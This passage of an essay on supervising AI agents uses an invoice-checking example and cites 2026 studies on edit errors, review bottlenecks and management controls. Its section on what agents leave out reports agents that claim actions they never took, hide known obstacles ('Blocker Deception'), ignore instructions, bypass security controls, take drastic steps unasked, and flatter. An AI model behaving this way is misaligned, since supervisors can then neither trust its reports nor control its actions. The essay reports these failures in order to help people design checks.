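About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures rather than a gradual build-up. In each of these failures, a single pair of edits did at least ten percentage points of damage. Gemini had no such failure in 62% of its runs. Stronger models had fewer large failures and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A supervisor would notice at a glance if half the ledger's entries were missing, but might not notice that the amounts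 of two reimbursements had been swapped.

How well a model does in a short trial is a poor guide to how well it will do on a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after twenty they scored 48% and 64%. Document length also matters, since GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from the context window raised the final scores of four GPT models by roughly 3 to 8 points. Giving the same models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, although the researchers say a better-designed system might do better.

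Laban and colleagues didn't have people make the same edits, so the experiment can't show whether an analyst would have done less damage. Nobody checked the documents between edits, as a careful supervisor would. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and the GPT models had improved from 15% to 72% over the previous sixteen months, so current models probably do less damage.

Because large failures caused most of the damage, a simple check after each edit might prevent much of it. For a ledger, a program could count the entries and add up the amounts before and after the edit, and restore the previous version if either changed. It would still miss two swapped amounts. Asking another model to compare the versions is a poor substitute. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from their comparison programs.

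### What the worker leaves out

Supervisors often rely on the worker's report to decide what to check. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, including cases where the agent's report is misleading. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities interested in programming, and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work.

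The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course of the work (11.5%) and reported actions it hadn't taken (10.3%). These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, so they don't show how often agents fail. People are more likely to write about dramatic or annoying failures, and they can't write about ones they didn't notice.

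Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read about five of the 23 types of failure and rated how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Users generally expected the more serious types, such as bypassing a security control or taking a drastic step without asking, to be harder to notice. The correlation between average seriousness and average ease of noticing was −0.61. If the users are right, errors in real work are more like the table's hidden errors than its obvious ones. But these were opinions about short written scenarios, and users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible did.

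A supervisor also can't reliably estimate an error rate from her memory of past failures. Before reading any scenarios, only about half of the users could describe a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it had experienced it. So she should write errors down as they happen.

An agent can also mislead her by leaving something out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

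Suppose March's bank statement is missing from the folder. If the agent mentions this, she knows which invoices to check, but if it reconciles what it can and reports that the job is done, she may never look. Omissions like this are expensive even when fairly rare. If they reduced her chance of catching the model's obvious errors from 95% to 85%, the expected cost per invoice would rise from $2.58 to $4.57, whether or not the agent meant to deceive her. She can require the agent to list every file it couldn't open, and she can compare that list with the log.

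Employees hide obstacles too, and no one has compared how often people and agents do so on the same work. Several of the users Mittal and colleagues studied had stopped relying on summaries. One now checks the agent's actual changes before accepting them. This is sensible but takes time, and another user complained on Reddit that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work themselves.

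### When output grows faster than checking

When a model speeds up work, a firm usually asks for more of it, and somebody has to check the extra work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's head of technology set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

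Ten months later, the developers' monthly output had roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests each to 44. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all the developers at the same time, and they couldn't tell how much of it was also due to AI. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

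The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because it had more developers, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to read:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |

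The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people commented on more of them than before. But on these figures, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace some human checks with automated ones. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, as well as outages and hard-to-maintain code. The figures would look much the same if lighter review were letting through faults that nobody has found yet.

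They also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month. After adjusting for size, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. Monthly spending on Claude Code also grew from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. By the end, that was about $19 per pull request, so the low price in the invoice table may not apply to harder work.

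It isn't clear how common this loss of review is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public software projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests, but the review rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Even so, human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased.

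The supervisor could easily make the same mistake with invoices. Suppose she has forty minutes for checking, and the model now processes eighty invoices instead of forty. She spends half as long on each, which halves the checking cost to $0.50 per invoice. If her chance of catching an obvious error falls from 95% to 75%, the expected cost per invoice rises from $2.58 to $6.06. Using the model now costs more than using the analyst did with full checking, even though the model is no worse than before. She should base how much she hands over on how much she can check, even if the model can produce more.

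### Is this just ordinary management?

Managers have always given work to people whose reasoning they can't fully follow. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argues that much of the resistance to delegating work to AI agents looks like a moral panic. He writes that what matters is the task, the controls and who remains accountable, as with a subordinate or a contractor. Schneier and Sanders likewise thought the old principles of management carry over well.

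Spinellis's examples show that the familiar problems can be very expensive even without AI. At Barings Bank, Nick Leeson controlled both his own trading and the office that recorded it, so he could hide his losses until they destroyed the bank in 1995. Boeing outsourced so much of its 787 aircraft that it struggled to see and fix problems at its suppliers, and the programme was nearly three years late. The usual remedies also suit AI agents. A firm can separate whoever does the work from whoever records it, and it can keep enough expertise in-house to judge the work.

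Research on teams of agents gives this view some support. Lattimer and colleagues applied ideas from the study of human organisations to GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a more elaborate organisation solved 78%, or about ten more problems than the independent agents. A simple system tends to stick to one line of reasoning, so the more elaborate one made agents explore alternatives and had a team check each promising answer.

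They also found that no single structure suits every job, as management researchers have long argued about people. On another set of tasks, ten agents worked either as one group or as several separate teams. The better arrangement depended on the task, and the choice made a difference of up to 13 percentage points. These results are promising for a supervisor who runs several agents, but 23 problems is a small sample, and checking is probably easier to organise for mathematics than for most office work.

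Spinellis thinks agents differ from employees in several ways. They can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors before anyone notices. They don't normally grow into more responsible roles, and they are less likely than a conscientious employee to object to an absurd instruction. Managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people, but have had little practice at spotting fluent reasoning from a false premise.

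The same formula applies to delegating work to people and to language models, but managers' habits about how much to check come from experience with people. A manager who checks one report in ten may be relying on the analyst to mention a missing bank statement and to ask about an odd payment. If an agent does neither, the manager needs to do a different amount of checking.

### Rules for different kinds of task

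When work is easy to check, the supervisor can hand nearly all of it to the model, even if the model makes more errors than a person would. For example, when the model matches payments to invoices, a program can confirm that the amounts add up. The supervisor should check every item and have the model redo the ones that fail. She needn't spend long finding out why the model made an error unless the same error keeps coming back. If it does, she should save a correction and test that it works.

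When work is expensive to check, a low error rate isn't enough reason to hand it to a model. It may be worth building a better check first. Suppose a program costs $1,000 to write, raises the chance of catching the model's hidden errors from 10% to 90%, and so saves about $4 per invoice. It would pay for itself after about 250 invoices. If no such check is possible, checking a sample works well for finding a fault that affects many invoices but poorly for finding isolated errors. For a small amount of important work, an analyst whose weaknesses are already known may be a better choice.

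If an action is hard to reverse, she should separate preparing it from carrying it out. The model can draft the payments, and a person can release them after checking the amounts and bank details. Spinellis would not give an agent final responsibility for irreversible financial transactions. Small batches also limit the damage from shared errors. If a fault costs $500 per payment, the firm can lose at most $25,000 if someone checks after every fifty payments, but $500,000 if a thousand go out together. When an action is easy to reverse, such as editing a document that has saved versions, she can give the model more freedom, provided somebody will notice mistakes.

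Work is harder to delegate when people disagree about the right answer, such as whether to forgive a regular supplier for a short delivery, because they can't agree on an error rate. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the evidence that models do best when they have something definite to check against. The supervisor can ask the model for the best case on each side, preferably before she reveals her own opinion, since it may otherwise agree with her. Someone who can be held accountable for the decision should then make it.

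Many tasks can move from one of these groups to another. Once the firm decides to accept a shortfall of up to 2%, a disputed question becomes a clear one, and the model can apply the rule to every delivery. Holding payments for a day makes mistakes easier to reverse. In each case, somebody has to set the rule or build the safeguard before handing over the task.

The supervisor should also keep some invoices for the analyst, even if the model is cheaper for all of them. Spinellis warns that professionals who delegate all their analysis may gradually lose the ability to judge it. If nobody at the firm has reconciled an invoice for two years, the supervisor will probably have become worse at catching errors, and the model's reports won't show that decline.
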